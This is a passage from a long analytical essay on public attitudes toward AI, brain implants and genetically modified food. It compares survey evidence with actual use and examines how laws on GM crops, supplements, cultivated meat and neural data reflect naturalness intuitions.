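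These questions are about sentient machines, while Eriksson's participants mostly judged practical uses, so a person could become more afraid of sentient machines and more comfortable with practical uses. Jacy Reese Anthis, one of the survey's researchers, told Gault that low-quality AI content, data centres and job losses had contributed to the negative mood. Using a chatbot at work may make someone more comfortable with that use without offsetting the effect of negative news about AI.

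What people learn from experience probably matters more than how much of it they have. Penn Today's *Would you trust AI for ethical advice?* describes a Wharton study in which most people preferred not to take ethical advice from a computer, but their attitudes changed once they saw how good the advice could be. Good advice would do little to persuade someone who objects to consulting a machine about right and wrong at all. Hardly anyone has experience of merging with AI, so the survey cannot show whether familiarity would make brain implants more acceptable.

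### AI as a moral issue

Eriksson's study explains why people accept some uses of AI more than others. *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence* (Oldemburgo de Mello, Côté and colleagues, 2026) examines why some people object to AI more than others do. Yoel Inbar, a member of the team, worked on the surveys of absolutist opposition to GM food, and the team asks similar questions about AI.

They first analyzed headlines from a large collection of American media published between 2018 and 2024, and found moral language about AI at levels comparable to those for GM food and vaccines. A co-author's summary, reprinted on the blog Marginal Revolution as *The moralization of artificial intelligence*, puts the number of headlines at 69,890 and ranks AI above both GM food and vaccines. Moral language about AI increased after the launches of ChatGPT and the image generator DALL-E, most sharply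 in the weeks after ChatGPT appeared.

Headlines show how journalists write about AI, which may differ from what the public thinks. American journalists may also write about AI differently from journalists elsewhere. *The Many Morals of AI* (Piper and Pearman, 2026) compared 12,924 English-language news articles about AI from North America, China, India and the Middle East, and found that the North American stories leaned towards caution.

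Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues then surveyed representative samples of Americans about several uses of AI. Outright opposition ranged from 6% to 44%, well below the 64% who opposed genetic engineering of plants and animals in the 2013 survey. Most opponents said their view did not depend on the consequences. They also tended to show two other signs of moral conviction: insensitivity to quantity (a small amount of the practice seems as wrong as a large amount) and universalism (the practice seems wrong everywhere, whatever the local customs).

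More than half of opponents said they would oppose a use of AI whatever its consequences, which amounts to at least 3% of the public for the least opposed use and at least 22% for the most opposed. An earlier version of the paper found such majorities among opponents of AI art, AI companions and legal AI, but not among opponents of a fourth use. As with GM food, these answers are better evidence of strong conviction than of support for an unconditional ban.

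People who moralized one use of AI tended to moralize the others, and a single underlying attitude fitted the answers better than separate attitudes to each use. Opponents mostly gave practical reasons. The researchers infer that people start with a general moral feeling and then look for practical reasons to justify it. But people who distrust AI companies, or who think AI makes too many mistakes, would also object to several uses and give practical reasons. Gray and Schein's argument about GM food also applies here, since opponents may condemn AI because they believe it does harm.

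The large differences between uses in Eriksson's study are compatible with people having a single general attitude toward AI. Someone who dislikes AI in general can still think a robot lover is much worse than an automated grocery order.

The strongest evidence is about behaviour. The researchers invited participants from the earlier surveys back 75 and 573 days later. According to another version of the abstract from Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, the participants graded work and would have benefited from using AI. People whose earlier moralization scores were one standard deviation higher used AI 42% less.

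Because of the long delay, a passing mood could not easily explain the result. The delay also avoids the problem of people adjusting one survey answer to match another. The result does not show that moral conviction caused the refusal, because people who moralize AI may also have less practice with it or less faith in its accuracy. It does not show bias either, since some participants may have cared more about avoiding AI than about the reward.

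Michael Inzlicht, a psychologist on the research team, calls people who moralize AI a minority in his introduction to *Some Things Are Not Negotiable. Is AI One of Them?* (Oldemburgo de Mello, 2026). He says her essay accepts that an absolute moral objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is, given what people know about AI and about moralization.

### Jobs that people want humans to do

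Most of the uses Eriksson studied are single tasks, but an employer may consider giving AI a whole job. In *Performance or Principle*, Friis and Riley (2025) surveyed Americans about 940 occupations to separate resistance based on performance, which should fade as AI improves, from resistance based on principle, which should remain. This distinction is close to the one between instrumental and ideational motives for preferring natural products.

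*Where does the limit of our consent to automation lie?*, from Poznań University of Economics and Business, summarizes a study in which 2,357 participants accepted automation for about 30% of occupations with AI as it was at the time. When they imagined AI that was better and cheaper than a human worker, the figure rose to 58%. Between 94% and 96% supported using AI to help people do their work.

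In *People Are Mostly OK With AI Taking Over Many Jobs*, an article carried by the Shanghai University of Finance and Economics, Riley concludes that the increase from 30% to 58% suggests much of the resistance is about performance. Participants were only ambivalent about some of the other 42% of occupations, so the figure does not show that people morally object to automating all of them. Allwork.Space's *Americans Support AI Taking 30% Of Jobs, According to New Study* (2026) reports that people most firmly opposed AI in work that depends on care, trust and human connection. By contrast, search marketing scored only 2.31 out of 7 for moral objection, according to Search Engine Journal's *Harvard Found The Public Has Little Objection To AI*.

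The survey collected 23,570 ratings, or about 25 per occupation, so small differences between two jobs' scores mean little. Differences between broad groups of jobs, such as care work and clerical work, are more reliable.

Eriksson's participants gave a robot that looks after children a score of 1.89 and a robot that looks after an elderly parent 2.82, compared with 5.40 for AI that takes over tedious work such as data entry. Most participants called both care robots unnatural, but 86% also thought the childcare robot was risky, and 68% thought the robot for elderly parents was. Fear for the person being cared for could therefore explain much of the objection to these robots.

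For some jobs, it is unclear whether people object to AI on principle or because they doubt it can do the work well. Participants asked to imagine an AI that is better than any human accountant can picture fewer errors and a lower bill. It is much harder to picture an AI that is better than any human at keeping a dying patient company if the patient wants another human being. Someone who refuses to automate that job may simply think a machine cannot do it, without objecting to machines on principle. Asking opponents of GM food to imagine that it is perfectly safe raises a similar problem.

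Employers can avoid some of this resistance by keeping people involved. In its summary of the study, the HBS AI Institute at Harvard recommends designs that preserve human contact in morally sensitive tasks and present AI as an aid. The nearly unanimous support for AI assistance suggests that this would reduce resistance, at least in surveys. But if a therapist approves whatever an AI recommends, the AI may in practice be making the decisions.

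### Identical work with an AI label

When surveys ask about whole jobs, people imagine both what the AI does and how well it does it. A test isolates dislike of AI better if it keeps the work the same and changes only who people think produced it, much as Rozin's group did with chemically identical medicines.

In *A moral Turing test*, a paper involving Google DeepMind, participants read justifications for moral and non-moral choices, some written by people and some by AI language models. They guessed who had written each one and said whether they agreed with it. They guessed correctly more often than chance but less than 75% of the time. They had no overall preference for the human justifications, and in especially difficult moral scenarios they favoured the AI's. Yet they agreed less with justifications they believed came from AI, whether or not that belief was correct.

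Participants chose the labels themselves, so this result may not show a penalty for AI. Someone who disliked an argument may have decided for that reason that a machine wrote it. The researchers found that participants tended to disagree with arguments that weighed costs against benefits, possibly because they expected AI to reason that way. If so, they may have disliked the arguments before attributing them to AI.

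*From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes studies that avoid this problem and reach a different result. Participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told some that their partner was an AI chatbot and others that it was a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and tried to change the participant's mind. People who thought they were talking to AI argued back less and were more easily persuaded.

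In pilot studies, participants described AI as harder to persuade than a person, often because they thought it had no real opinions or had fixed ones. They therefore saw little point in arguing with it. A person can find a chatbot less human and still be more influenced by it, so disapproval of AI gives limited protection against its arguments. However, the topic was when to exercise, a low-stakes question on which few people have moral convictions. Tomaino's participants might have argued harder if the chatbot had tried to change their minds about abortion.

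## Opinion polls compared with what people use

In one of the AI studies, Americans who had moralized AI used it less when researchers tested them again months later, so survey answers do predict behaviour to some extent. National polls are a rougher guide to what people use. Most Americans favour brain implants for paralysed people, but hardly anyone has one. Nearly half use AI every week, though few expect it to be good for society.

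### Brain chips in 2016 and 2021

In March 2016, Pew Research Center asked American adults about a chip that surgeons might one day implant in healthy people to give them "a much improved ability to concentrate and process information". Digital Trends reported a sample of 4,726. Pew published the results in *Public opinion on the future use of brain implants* (2016). In November 2021, it asked 10,260 adults similar questions and published the results in *Public cautious about enhancing cognitive function using computer chip implants* (2022).

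| Answer | 2016 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Would want the implant | 32% | 20% |
| Would not want it | 66% | 78% |
| It is "meddling with nature and crosses a line we should not cross" | 51% | 63% |
| It is no different from other ways people better themselves | 46% | 35% |
| Had heard at least a little about the idea | 38% | 37% |

Opposition grew by 12 points on both main questions between 2016 and 2021. Some of the change may come from the wording, since the later survey described a slightly different benefit and asked about "widespread use". The change appeared at both ends of the religious scale, so religion does not explain it. The share of atheists who saw the chip as ordinary self-improvement fell from 72% to 61%, and the share of white evangelicals who saw it as meddling with nature rose from 69% to 79%. People had heard no more about the idea in 2021 than in 2016, so greater familiarity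 cannot explain the change either.

The 2016 survey shows why the 63% cannot be taken as the share of Americans with a naturalness objection. That year, 51% chose the sentence about meddling with nature, but only 37% called the implant morally unacceptable. At least 14% of adults therefore agreed that the implant crosses a line "we should not cross" but did not call it morally unacceptable.

Pew also asked the 37% for their reasons. Of them, 19% said the implant would disrupt nature and 21% said it would change God's plan, which is about 7% and 8% of all adults. Both figures are minimums, because Pew did not ask anyone else why they objected. Still, the gap resembles the one Cusimano and colleagues found for disgust over GM food, where many people accepted the word when it appeared in a question, but few used it unprompted.

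The 2021 survey found other worries. More than three-quarters of people expected chips to come into use before anyone fully understood their health effects, and about half thought hackers would often access users' information. Only 24% thought the chips would improve people's decisions. According to Fortune (2022), 59% found the chips more acceptable if users could switch the effects off. An off switch doesn't make a chip less artificial, although some people may feel more comfortable with an alteration they can undo.

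Pew found that 78% would not want a brain chip themselves, which Fortune reported as 78% who "oppose" the chips. When Pew asked whether widespread use would be good or bad for society, 56% said bad, 13% said good and 31% were not sure.

### The same chip for a paralysed patient

Pew Research Center's *Computer chips in human brains* gives 2021 levels of support for particular uses of brain chips. Support was 77% for helping paralysed people move and 64% for treating age-related mental decline, but only 32% for turning thoughts directly into text and 25% for searching the internet by thought.

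These figures limit how many people can object to brain implants as such. If 63% of adults think an enhancing chip crosses a line and 77% favour a chip for paralysis, at least 40% must hold both views (63 + 77 − 100). So at least three in five of the people who chose "meddling with nature" support putting a chip in a paralysed person's brain. The experiments had led us to expect this large gap between treatment and enhancement.

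The low support for turning thoughts into text probably depends on the wording of Pew's question, which didn't mention a patient. Silverman reports that Neuralink's first participant with ALS, a disease that gradually paralyses people, could type and communicate using only his brain signals. If Pew had described someone who could no longer speak, support would very likely have been higher.

Neuralink's first human implant, in January 2024, does not seem to have changed many minds. *Computer chip technology* (Simeon, 2024) describes a YouGov poll from that year in which 20% of people across 17 international markets said they would consider a brain chip. YouGov reports that 76% of Americans would not, close to the 78% Pew found three years earlier, nor would 79% of people in Britain and 65% in both Hong Kong and Singapore. According to Simeon, the question did not say what the chip would do,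 so some people may have pictured a treatment and others a gadget.

More recent British evidence comes from a citizens' jury, a small group that studies a question before giving its view. Nesta convened 20 members of the public in March 2026 for Britain's data protection regulator. MLex's *Don't ban neurotech, ensure strong regulation of brain data, watchdog report says* (2026) reports that the jurors opposed a ban, which they thought could hold back medicine, and wanted robust rules for brain data. The jury was too small to represent the country, but its members had spent longer considering the subject than poll respondents do.

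### How many people have an implant

Published counts of people with brain implants differ widely, mainly because they count different things. *On the Horizon* (2026), from the US Congress's audit office (GAO), separates implants that read and decode brain signals from those that only stimulate the brain. *Payers, Proof, and Public Trust* (Jha, Liu and colleagues, 2026) lists the brain-computer interface trials described in published research and compares them with deep brain stimulation, in which electrodes deliver pulses to treat conditions such as Parkinson's disease. The Genetic Literacy Project's *100 people globally use brain-computer interfaces in clinical trials* (2025) gives a rounder, less well-documented number.

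| Number of people | What the figure counts | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 70 | Users of signal-decoding implants in trials worldwide, up to September 2024 | GAO |
| About 100 | People with implanted BCIs in trials, April 2025 | Genetic Literacy Project |
| 45 | Participants in the published trials since 2000, added up from a list | Jha and colleagues |
| More than 30 | Neuralink's own participants, November 2026 | Silverman |
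| More than 244,000 | Patients who have had deep brain stimulation since 1997 | Jha and colleagues |

GAO notes that only people with medical needs have these implants, so the signal-decoding figures include no healthy people who wanted a better memory. The figures don't measure demand among patients either. NSCEB's *Securing U.S. Leadership in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2026), a paper by the staff of a US biotechnology commission, reports that no implanted BCI is on sale in the United States and that only select hospitals can perform most of the operations. An American who wants one has to qualify for a trial.

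Deep brain stimulation is a better test, because patients have been able to get it for decades. American regulators first approved it in 1997, and Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people, began covering it nationally in 2003. But Jha and colleagues report that only 1–2% of eligible American patients with Parkinson's disease or essential tremor have the operation each year. Because this is a yearly rate, the share who eventually have it will be higher. Among 665,765 Medicare patients with Parkinson's between 2007 and 2009, only about 1% had it, though it would not have suited all of them.

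Jha and colleagues blame patients' perception of the risks, the delay before benefits appear and unequal access. Black patients with Parkinson's were five times less likely than white patients to receive the treatment between 2002 and 2018. Some patients may also dislike having wires in the brain, but the figures don't measure how many. Most of the 77% of Americans who favour chips for paralysis are supporting other people's access to them.

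### Study drugs and memory supplements

Healthy people who want to think better can already take prescription stimulants if they are willing to break the rules. Wilson Compton and colleagues found in a large US government survey from 2015 and 2016 that about 2% of adults had misused these drugs in the past year. More than half of those people, or roughly 1% of all adults, said their main reason was to stay alert or concentrate. "Misuse" also covers patients who took more than their doctor prescribed, so not all of these people were healthy, but some users will not have admitted to misuse.

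Memory supplements are easier to buy. GAO reported in 2017 that their US sales had risen from $353 million in 2006 to $643 million in 2015. These figures measure spending rather than the number of buyers, and they cover all supplements sold for memory, including products people wouldn't consider especially natural.

A person who distrusts study drugs but buys ginkgo, a plant extract, may be showing a naturalness preference. Or she may just be buying what is easy to get, since the law regulates supplements more lightly than medicines and she needs no prescription. Sales figures can't separate these reasons, but they do show that many people will pay for a product marketed as improving memory, so wanting to improve a healthy mind is not in itself unusual or shameful.

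### Worried users of AI

With AI the mismatch is reversed, and use is much more common than enthusiasm. In June 2025, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,023 American adults. Half were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, 38% were equally concerned and excited, and 10% were more excited than concerned (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). In a Pew survey a year later, 16% expected AI to have a positive effect on society over the next 20 years and around 40% expected a negative one (*Only 16 percent of Americans think AI will have a positive impact*, 2026).

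A poll of 2,000 Americans for the Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for tighter control of advanced AI, found that 46% used AI tools at least weekly, while 44% had used them little or not at all. Respondents reported their own use, and "AI tools" could mean anything from a chatbot to a photo editor.

Many weekly users of AI must be uneasy about it. In Pew's survey, 88% of adults were at least as concerned as excited. If 46% use AI weekly, at least 34% of adults (88 + 46 − 100) belong to both groups, which is about three-quarters of weekly users. This is an approximation because the two polls were a few months apart and used different samples, but no plausible error would make enthusiasts the majority of weekly users.

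People also distinguish between AI in general and AI that helps with their own chores. Kennedy, Yam and colleagues (2025) found in *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* that a majority would let AI assist with day-to-day tasks, and a majority also wanted more control over how AI is used in their lives. These answers are consistent, since a person may welcome help with a difficult letter and still resent the software that screens their job application.

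These polls are less informative about AI agents, because assistance with daily tasks could mean either a suggested shopping list or a program that orders and pays for the shopping. A question about voting comes closer to delegating a serious decision. In March 2026, Verasight's *2026 Client Omnibus Survey* (2026) asked 1,000 American adults how comfortable they would be using a chatbot to help them choose a candidate in the midterm elections. The share who were very or somewhat comfortable was 35% among people under 30, 48% among those aged 30 to 49, 38% among those aged 50 to 64 and 22% among those 65 and over. The chatbot in the question only advises, so the answers may overstate how many people would let an agent act without asking them first.

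The use of AI agents is also weak evidence of public approval. In a mid-2025 survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, 23% of respondents said their organizations were expanding the use of agents somewhere in the business, and another 39% said they were experimenting with them. These figures reflect employers' decisions, and the employees who work alongside agents may have had no say.

### AI companions

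People disapprove more strongly of AI in intimate life than of office software. Eriksson's participants rated a romance with an AI robot among the least acceptable of 100 uses. According to Slashdot's summary of the Pew survey, most Americans do not support a role for AI in personal matters such as religion or matchmaking.

Many young people use AI companions anyway. Common Sense Media, an American organization that studies children's use of media, surveyed 1,060 teenagers aged 13 to 17 in spring 2025. It described companions to them as digital friends or characters they could talk to. Seventy-two per cent had used one at least once, and about half used one regularly. A third had used them for social purposes, including friendship, emotional support and romantic role-play.

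The 72% therefore includes teenagers who tried a talking cartoon character once out of curiosity. The teenagers who use companions are mostly different people from the adults who disapprove of them, so the figures don't prove that anyone is acting against their own convictions. They do suggest that adults' disapproval has done little to keep companions away from their children. Companion apps are private and often free, and a teenager can try one without first deciding whether she approves of it.

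### Test-tube babies and clones

In vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors fertilise an egg outside the body and place the embryo in the womb, once seemed as unnatural as brain chips do now. In 1969, a Harris poll found that most Americans thought producing "test-tube babies" was against God's will. The first IVF baby, Louise Brown, was born in England in July 1978. Within weeks, a Gallup poll found that about 60% of Americans favoured the procedure and a little over a quarter opposed it. By 2024, 82% told Gallup that IVF was morally acceptable, and 10% said it was wrong.

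The early polls used different questions, so the difference between their results doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Someone could believe that God disapproved of IVF and still not want to deny it to a childless couple. Most Americans were already in favour when almost none of them could have met a child conceived this way, so long familiarity with IVF can't explain their support. Seeing a healthy baby with delighted parents may have been enough to settle their greatest fear, that the child would not be normal.

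One objection to IVF has survived decades of routine use. In the same 2024 poll, 49% of Americans said it is acceptable to destroy frozen embryos left over from IVF, and 43% said it is not. People who regard an embryo as a human being think destroying it harms someone, and the birth of more healthy babies through IVF gives them no reason to change their minds. This fits Gray and Schein's view that moral objections depend on perceived harm better than it fits the idea that people dislike artificial conception in general.

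Human cloning has remained unpopular. Scientists cloned Dolly the sheep in 1996, and in 2001 Gallup found that 88% of Americans thought cloning humans was morally wrong. Two decades later, more than four in five still did. Films and news stories had made the idea familiar, but there was no cloned child to reassure people, and few patients needed cloning. Opposition to GM food has also lasted, and shoppers who eat it rarely notice any benefit.

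These three cases suggest that the passing of time matters less than whether people can see somebody the technology has helped. But three cases are not many, and they differ in more than their benefits. Cloning, for example, would be dangerous for the child.

### Why polls and behaviour come apart

People asked about a hypothetical implant have to imagine the benefit, the operation and the price. Polls can overestimate use because saying yes doesn't commit anyone to surgery, and they can underestimate it because people who say no might feel differently after ten years of being unable to pick up a cup. Deep brain stimulation shows how far use can lag behind approval when a treatment requires brain surgery. By contrast, people can try a chatbot in a minute and stop whenever they like.

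People may also privately want the benefits of something they publicly disapprove of. In Pew's 2021 survey, 20% of adults said they would want an enhancing chip, but only 13% thought widespread use would be good for society. At least 7% therefore wanted a chip without thinking that its widespread use would be good.

People may use a technology they oppose because they feel pressure to, which isn't necessarily hypocrisy. Six in ten people expected that most people would feel pressure to get a brain chip if chips became common. In an office where everyone would prefer that nobody had an implant, an employee may still get one to keep her job once half the staff have them. The growing number of implants would then look like growing acceptance, even if everyone wished the technology had never arrived. The same could be true of AI at work.

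People also use technologies without noticing. Some of the 44% who told the Future of Life Institute's pollsters that they used AI little or not at all presumably have email accounts with spam filters. According to Slashdot's summary of the Pew survey, many Americans think it's important to be able to spot text, pictures or video made by AI but don't trust themselves to do it. Self-reports therefore undercount use, and people's unnoticed use of a technology doesn't show whether they consent to it.

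### Whether familiarity weakens objections

Americans have become more worried about AI as it has spread, contrary to the simplest version of the prediction, that people object less to a technology as it becomes more common. Faverio and Kikuchi report that the share of Americans who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 37% in 2021 to 50% in 2025, and the Sentience Institute's surveys also found that opinion had become more negative since 2021. Concern was lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked, so what people hear about AI and who they expect to profit from it may matter more than how common it is.

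The evidence better supports a narrower claim, that people who have used or heard of a technology tend to accept it more. In Eriksson's study, people with experience of a particular use tended to find that use more acceptable. In Pew's 2016 survey, 40% of those who had heard at least a little about brain implants said they would want one for enhancement, compared with 28% of those who had heard nothing. Both results could arise because people who are already interested seek out the technology or information about it. The 2021 survey also shows a limit to what information alone can do, since people who had heard of enhancing chips were less likely to be undecided but hardly less likely to be opposed. Among them, 19% thought the chips a good idea for society, compared with 13% of all adults, but 55% thought them a bad idea, almost the same share as among all adults.

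I expect medical implants to follow IVF's path more closely than AI has. The patients are easy to sympathize with, the benefit is easy to film, as when a paralysed hand closes around a cup, and most Americans already support this use. But accepting an implant for paralysis may not lead people to accept a chip for a healthy office worker. Americans have had nearly thirty years to get used to electrodes that calm Parkinson's tremors, and in 2021 most still thought a chip for faster thinking crossed a line.

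## What legislators and regulators restrict

If naturalness bias shapes regulation, the strictest laws should apply to whatever people find least natural, even when other things are just as risky. But legislators also respond to lobbying, evidence of harm, and worries about children and privacy. What a law covers and leaves out often shows its purpose better than its supporters' speeches do.

### Crops made in different ways

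Rozin's 2005 study found that how natural a thing seems depends more on how it was processed than on what it contains. Some laws are similarly process-based, meaning that the rules depend on how a thing was produced rather than on the characteristics of the finished product. *Rethinking gene-edited crop regulation* gives Canada as an example of the alternative, product-based approach. According to *Regulatory hurdles for genome editing*, Canadian regulators review any plant with a trait that is new to the country and could affect safety, even if a breeder produced it by ordinary crossing.

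The European Union regulates genetically modified organisms (GMOs) according to how they were made. Its 2001 directive, quoted in the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court* (2018), defines a GMO as an organism whose genes have been changed in a way that "does not occur naturally by mating and/or natural recombination". GMOs need a risk assessment, authorisation and a label. But the directive exempts mutation breeding, in which breeders expose plants to radiation or chemicals to cause random mutations and keep the plants with useful ones. In 2004 the US National Research Council judged this method more likely to cause unintended genetic changes than moving genes between species.

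In 2018 the Court of Justice of the European Union considered whether the exemption for older methods, such as radiation, also covered newer ones such as gene editing, which changes DNA at a chosen point. It held that plants made by either method are GMOs, because neither method alters genes in a natural way, but that only the older methods are exempt, because they have a long safety record (*Organisms obtained by mutagenesis are GMOs*, 2018). The court said that the newer methods might carry risks similar to those of inserting a foreign gene, and that they produce new varieties much faster. "Yesterday it wasn't a GMO, and now it's a GMO," a plant scientist, Jansson, said of his gene-edited cabbage, as quoted by EU Law Analysis (2018).

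Naturalness therefore explains how the directive defines a GMO, but not why it exempts irradiated plants. Familiarity explains the exemption better, although decades of use without known harm are also evidence of safety.

The EU has since changed its rules on gene-edited crops. According to the European Commission, a new regulation entered into force on 16 July 2026 and will apply from 17 July 2028. Until then, the 2001 rules still cover these crops. Under the new regulation, plants whose changes could also have occurred naturally or through conventional breeding fall into Category 1. Once an authority has confirmed this, they are exempt from the GMO rules, and only their seed needs a label. Plants with more complex changes fall into Category 2 and still require authorisation.

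| Plant | EU rules until July 2028 | EU rules afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Herbicide-tolerant, bred with radiation | Exempt from GMO rules | Exempt from GMO rules |
| Herbicide-tolerant, made by a small gene edit | Full GMO rules | Category 2 |
| Drought-tolerant, made by a small gene edit | Full GMO rules | Category 1 |
| Contains a gene from an unrelated species | Full GMO rules | Full GMO rules |

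The European Parliament described this as a shift towards regulating plants by their final genetic make-up instead of how they were made, in a statement reprinted in Europe Sun's *EP adopts new genomic techniques for plants to boost innovation*. That is only partly true, since the two herbicide-tolerant plants in the table could be genetically very similar and still face different rules. The test for category 1 also keeps nature as its standard, because it depends on whether the same plant could have arisen naturally. Hungary objected that the categories take no account of a plant's new properties or their risks. Austria, Croatia, Slovakia and Slovenia also raised objections, mostly about labelling and missing risk assessments. These objections appear in the Council of the European Union's *Draft Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026).

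The clearest case of a rule based on naturalness is the ban on using either category of plant in organic farming. The ban applies even though the Council of the European Union's *Draft Statement of the Council's Reasons* (2026) describes category 1 plants as equivalent to conventional ones. Anthropocene Magazine's *Neither conventional nor GMO* (2025) reports that lawmakers excluded both categories because the techniques do not fit the current concept of organic production or what consumers think organic means. This need not be a bias, since people who buy organic food may be paying for the way it is farmed.

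American practice is also mixed. *Plants Developed by New Genetic Modification Techniques* describes a system that was meant to focus on product risks, but in which the method of inserting genes triggered review for most of the plants the Department of Agriculture regulated. Labelling is moving towards process too. Zimmerman (2026), in *More ultraprocessed foods could carry GMO labels after court ruling*, reports that the department must rewrite its standards by 2028 because a judge rejected an exemption for highly refined ingredients. Refined sugar from a modified beet may contain no detectable modified DNA, so a label would mostly describe the sugar's origin.

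### Supplements and the 1994 act

American law is far more lenient with dietary supplements. Under the Dietary Supplement Health and Education Act of 1994, a company can sell a supplement without first proving that it works. Most ingredients need no safety approval either, though a company must notify the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before selling certain new ones. The FDA generally has to show that a product is unsafe before removing it. The agency proposed limits on ephedra, a plant stimulant, in 1997, but did not ban it until 2004, after reports of heart attacks, strokes and deaths.

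In *Emergency Department Visits for Adverse Events Related to Dietary Supplements*, Andrew Geller and colleagues (2015) used ten years of records from 63 hospitals to estimate that supplements cause about 23,000 emergency visits a year in the United States. About a fifth of these visits were by children who had swallowed supplements unsupervised, and many older patients had choked on large pills, so the total does not measure how toxic the ingredients are. But weight-loss and energy products sent many young adults to hospital with chest pain or a racing heart.

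The act covers synthetic vitamins as well as herbs, so Congress did not simply exempt natural products. Industry pressure explains the act at least as well as naturalness bias does, since manufacturers and health-food shops had organised a huge letter-writing campaign against tighter rules. Congress also declared in the act that safety problems with supplements were relatively rare.

The FDA's interpretation of the act is closer to a pure naturalness rule. In draft guidance from 2016, the agency said that a compound extracted from a plant can count as a dietary ingredient, but a synthetic copy generally does not, because the copy was never part of a plant. The two can be chemically identical, like the pairs of products in Rozin's experiments. But the FDA was interpreting a list of ingredients that Congress wrote, so the guidance is poor evidence of how FDA officials felt about synthetic chemicals.

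### State bans on cultivated meat

In May 2024 Florida became the first US state to ban the manufacture and sale of cultivated meat, which companies make by growing animal cells in tanks. The National Agricultural Law Center's *Alternative Protein Laws State Compilation* also lists bans in Alabama, Indiana, Mississippi, Montana, Nebraska and Texas. The Indiana and Texas bans last two years. South Dakota has since added a five-year ban, which began in July 2026. RFD News' *Alternative Protein Laws Keep Changing Across Farm States* (2026) reports that Mississippi has also banned cultivated dairy products.

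These laws cannot be a response to measured harm, because almost nobody has eaten cell-cultured meat. Two US restaurants served it briefly in 2023, and by April 2026 no company was producing it for sale in the country, according to CSG Midwest's *Cell-cultured meat remains focus of new laws and legislation across the Midwest* (2026). The FDA had told one producer, Upside Foods, that it had no questions about the safety of the company's chicken, and the Department of Agriculture had cleared the company to sell it. Legislators could still reasonably worry about a food with no track record.

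Florida's politicians spoke openly about protecting ranchers. Upside Foods sued the state, and its complaint (Upside Foods, 2024) describes Governor Ron DeSantis signing the ban behind a sign that read "SAVE OUR BEEF". The only speakers who were not public officials came from the state cattlemen's association. According to the company, DeSantis raised no food-safety concern and said Florida had left plant-based burgers alone because their makers did not market them as real meat. A plant-based burger that "bleeds" with a protein made by modified yeast is hardly natural, so the exemption makes more sense if the aim was to stop a direct competitor to beef than if it was to keep food natural.

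The complaint is one side's account, but the judges who ruled against Upside described the case made for the law in similar terms. Brasher (2026), in *Upside Foods Inc v. Commissioner, Florida Department of Agriculture and Consumer Services*, wrote that the law's promoters had stressed both that the product was experimental and that it threatened Florida's farming industry. The appeals court held in March 2026 that federal poultry law does not override the ban. The appeal did not cover Upside's separate claim that Florida is unlawfully restricting trade between states.

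Supporters also appealed to naturalness. Florida's agriculture commissioner, Wilton Simpson, called cultivated meat "untested, synthetic" in Southeast AgNet's *Florida Fake Meat Ban Withstands Appeals Court Challenge* (2026) and "Frankenmeat" in a statement quoted by Agri007 (2026). Nebraska's ban classifies cultivated meat as "adulterated" food, a term that implies contamination. South Dakota's governor vetoed a bill with the same classification but accepted the temporary ban.

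Industry pressure is the better explanation in Florida, but it doesn't explain everything. Scott-Reid (2025), in *Lab-Grown Meat Bans Are Spreading*, reports that some ranchers oppose the bans. Kansas has more cattle than Florida, Alabama and Mississippi combined, yet CSG Midwest lists only a labelling law there. Unease about lab-grown meat may lower the political risk of a ban, since few voters will miss the product, while cattle farmers give politicians a reason to pass it.

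### Brain implants and brain data

American law defines a medical device by its intended use, which regulators infer largely from the maker's claims. The definition covers products meant to affect the structure or function of the body, so a memory chip for healthy people would need approval, as a chip for paralysis does. The FDA would weigh the probable benefit to health against the probable risk of injury. Since a paralysed patient has more to gain from the same surgery, even a regulator without a naturalness bias would approve the medical implant first.

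The FDA regulates enhancement products lightly when the risk is low. Under its "general wellness" policy, the agency largely leaves alone a headband sold to help people concentrate, but the policy does not cover implants. Both are meant to improve a healthy mind, so the agency is separating them by risk.

The EU treats some enhancement devices more strictly. In December 2022 it put brain stimulators with no medical purpose into its highest risk class, even if they are worn outside the skull. The Commission cited possible effects ranging from headaches to seizures and abnormal brain development. Chris Baeken and other brain-stimulation researchers objected in 2023 that the safety evidence did not support this classification. If they are right, the rule comes closer than the American ones to penalising enhancement itself, though caution about untrained people using the devices at home could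 also explain it.

Other laws protect the data a device reads from the nervous system. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. Supporters could cite *Safeguarding Brain Data* (2024), in which Jared Genser, Stephen Damianos and Rafael Yuste reviewed the policies of 30 consumer neurotechnology companies and found that 29 appeared to have access to users' neural data with no meaningful limits.

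California's definition of neural data covers signals from nerves in the limbs as well as from the brain, so it can apply to a wristband. Privacy explains this breadth better than a wish to keep electronics out of the brain. But the definition leaves out anything a company infers from non-neural information. If one company uses headset readings to infer that a user is depressed and another infers it from her typing, only the first has used neural data. Legislators may see the brain as more private, or more sacred, than a keyboard. Daniel Susser and Laura Cabrera argued in *Brain Data in Context* (2023) against giving brain data special treatment, because other data can reveal just as much about a person's mind.

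UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted a non-binding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology in November 2025. UNESCO advises against non-therapeutic use by children and young people, whose brains are still developing, and warns employers against using neurotechnology to monitor productivity. Concerns about child safety and privacy explain both. UNESCO also calls for protecting the "inviolability" of the human mind. That word could express an intuition about purity or simply a demand for consent.

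Several US states have laws against forcing people to have microchips implanted. Wisconsin passed the first in 2006, with a penalty of up to $10,000, and California and North Dakota followed in 2007. These laws were aimed at identification tags under the skin, not at brain implants. Adults can still choose to have a chip, which suggests that the legislators objected to coercion more than to the chip.

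When Virginia's House of Delegates passed a similar bill in 2010, its sponsor, Mark Cole, said his main concern was privacy. He also told the Washington Post he worried that the chips could become the "mark of the beast" from the Book of Revelation. Evidently, a legislator can support the same bill out of both a concern about privacy and an intuition about purity.

### Drugs for healthy people

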